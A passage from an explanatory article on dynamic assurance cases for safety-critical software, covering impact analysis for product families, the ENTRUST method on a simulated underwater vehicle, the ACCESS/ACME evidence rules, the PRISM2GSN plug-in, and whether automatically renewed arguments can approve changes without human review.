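The last two points concern the tools rather than the cars, so engineers can generally establish them once and reuse the result. The researchers proved that if an argument template is valid for single products, its lifted version is valid for the whole family. They formalised the framework in the proof assistant Lean. The proof covers the templates but not the model checker. In Chechik's driver-assistance example, expert review supports points 3 and 4.

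The method also handles changes to the whole family at once. Chechik adds adaptive cruise control to the driver-assistance family, along with its new speed-limit alarm, and changes the alarm system so that drivers can view past alarms. One existing goal concerns an alarm for unknown following distance, which only cars with a front radar have. Under the family's rules, eight combinations of features include that radar:

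| Cars with a front radar | Combinations | Verdict on the old model-checking result |
|---|---|---|
| Without the alarm system | 2 | Reuse |
| With the alarm system but not the new cruise control | 3 | Recheck |
| With the new cruise control | 3 | Revise |

The "recheck" verdict may be a false positive, because a list of past alarms should not affect how quickly the driver regains control. The analysis detects only a change to part of the state machine, so an engineer or a new run of the model checker has to determine whether that change affects the driver's response.

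The researchers implemented these methods in an assurance tool. In their main case study, they developed an assurance case for a family of medical devices and then changed it.

### Completing the argument during a mission

Some systems reconfigure themselves while in use, so engineers cannot finish the assurance cases in advance. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method in which engineers prepare part of the argument and the software fills in the rest during operation.

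They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors for measuring properties of the ocean. It had four requirements:

- **R1:** Take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres.
- **R2:** Use no more than 120 joules on the sensors every 10 metres.
- **R3:** Among the settings that satisfy R1 and R2, choose the one with the best balance of energy use and speed.
- **R4:** Stop if the controller finds no suitable setting within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate.

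Before the mission, the researchers used a model checker to verify the controller, including its compliance with R4. The evidence for the other three requirements depends on how well the sensors are working at the time, so the argument contained placeholders for it.

In one test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. If it had kept these settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres. The controller used PRISM to analyse 147 combinations of speed and sensors, and chose sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. It then added the new settings and PRISM's results to the argument.

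Verifying the controller before deployment typically took several minutes per property, and always less than 12. During operation, each new analysis took less than 1.5 seconds for the underwater vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the second case study, a currency-trading system. This time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of possible settings. Engineers still have to develop the models with tool support, and they have to prepare the partial argument, assemble the controller and deploy the system by hand.

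The completed argument can also be wrong even if the analysis has no errors. In the underwater example, the controller starts a new analysis only when a sensor's measurement rate changes. If algae grew on a sensor and made it less accurate but not slower, the argument would still contain the claim of 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres.

### Rerunning rules and proofs

*ACCESS* takes a broader approach. Engineers attach a rule or proof to each item of evidence, and a tool called ACME reruns the rules and proofs. The main example is the underwater vehicle with the mode-switching safety controller described earlier.

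One rule reads a spreadsheet of possible failures in the power supply of the vehicle's proximity sensor. Safety-related parts have a combined failure rate of 129 per billion hours, of which 8.5 could violate a safety goal without any safety mechanism catching them. The rule calculates

1 − 8.5/129 = 93.4%

and compares this with a target of 90%. The microcontroller's error correction catches 99% of its memory failures. If engineers replaced it with a version that caught only 90%, the 8.5 would rise to 17.5 and the result would fall to 86.4%. ACME would then mark the evidence as failed the next time it evaluated the case.

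Rules can also cause false alarms or check the wrong thing. Another rule looks up transitions in the controller's state machine by name, so it would fail if an engineer renamed one without changing its behaviour. The text describes this rule as checking transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the published code looks up t4, t6 and t7.

ACME can also check a vehicle's data while the vehicle is operating. In a simulation, it evaluated the assurance case every 50 milliseconds and checked whether the obstacle sensor's readings were within fixed ranges. A sensor stuck on one plausible value would pass this check. So would a sensor that had never sent any data, because the stored readings start at zero, zero is within every range, and the rule does not check the time of the reading.

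The tool took 0.1 seconds to evaluate a set of models with 109 elements and 4.1 seconds for one with 5,689, the largest from the real projects. It ran out of memory on the largest artificial set. Even the smallest set takes twice as long as the 50-millisecond interval, so engineers would have to limit such frequent checks to a small part of a real case.

The researchers also timed three engineers who each used a different method to develop the same two subsystems. For a power supply, the engineer who worked entirely by hand took 505 minutes, the one with general modelling tools took 262 and the one with ACME took 87. For a navigation unit, the times were 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes. The manual times leave out the run-time stages, so they understate the difference. Only one engineer used each method, so some of the difference may be due to the engineers themselves.

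### Rebuilding the argument when a file changes

The framework in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* is meant to cover design, operation and later changes. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. The robot slows down above one radiation threshold and stops above a higher one.

The researchers built a plug-in called PRISM2GSN for the Eclipse development environment. When an engineer saves a file of properties about the robot, the plug-in performs three steps:

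1. It runs PRISM on the robot's model.
2. It extracts the results, which may be true or false, a probability or an expected amount.
3. It generates a GSN argument with one goal per property, each linked to the formal property and PRISM's result.

The plug-in responds only to changes in property files. If an engineer makes the robot's battery drain faster in the model and leaves the properties alone, the argument keeps the old results until somebody saves the property file again.

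The plug-in also cannot tell whether a property means what its description claims. One description promises that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

where F means "eventually", rad = 1 is warning-level radiation and sw = 1 is the cautious mode. It requires only that the two occur together at some point. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy it. Other properties ask for a probability without setting a limit, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. If that chance rose from 1% to 20%, the plug-in would put the new number into the argument, and a person would have to notice that it was too high.

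Engineers have to link results from the RoboChart models by hand. They also label each generated argument to show which claims need monitoring during operation and how much work renewing the evidence would take. The researchers have so far built only the design phase, but they plan to use these labels to reopen claims when a monitor detects a problem, and to sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after an update.

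### Whether a renewed argument can authorise a change

A program that can update the argument and confirm that every check passes could also approve the change. The main reason to allow this is speed. Calinescu and colleagues write that adapting software is often too complex or costly for human operators, and that an underwater vehicle cannot contact its operator during a mission. If the vehicle had to wait for approval, it would have to stop every time a sensor slowed down. Stopping is reasonably safe under water but not on a motorway. Annable and colleagues expect that existing methods will not keep up with the demand for over-the-air updates.

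Researchers also leave room for human control. ENTRUST lets operators approve major reconfigurations. Calinescu and colleagues cite British aviation rules that allowed small unmanned aircraft to adapt functions such as collision avoidance, provided they stayed within sight of an operator. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes automation for low-impact claims and human work for high-stakes ones. *ACCESS* requires that evaluating the assurance case never take control of the system, although the system may use the result to decide to enter a safe state.

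These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of change. The underwater vehicle chooses from 147 settings, using requirements that people wrote before the mission, and it stops if none is suitable. People have in effect already reviewed its choices. Adding adaptive cruise control to a car, by contrast, can create hazards that nobody has analysed. An impact analysis can show that a goal is missing for the new alarm, but people still have to work out what could go wrong with the new function.

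The hardest case is an update for which the analysis marks every existing claim "reuse". The shuttle's new brake software could get this result because the stopping time improves, the brake lights still work, and no link leads to the passenger test. Automatic approval would save the most work, but it would miss the effect of harder braking on passengers. A human reviewer might also miss it, but could at least ask who else the change affects. For changes to safety-related functions, reviewers should therefore examine some of the claims that the program cleared as well as the ones it flagged.
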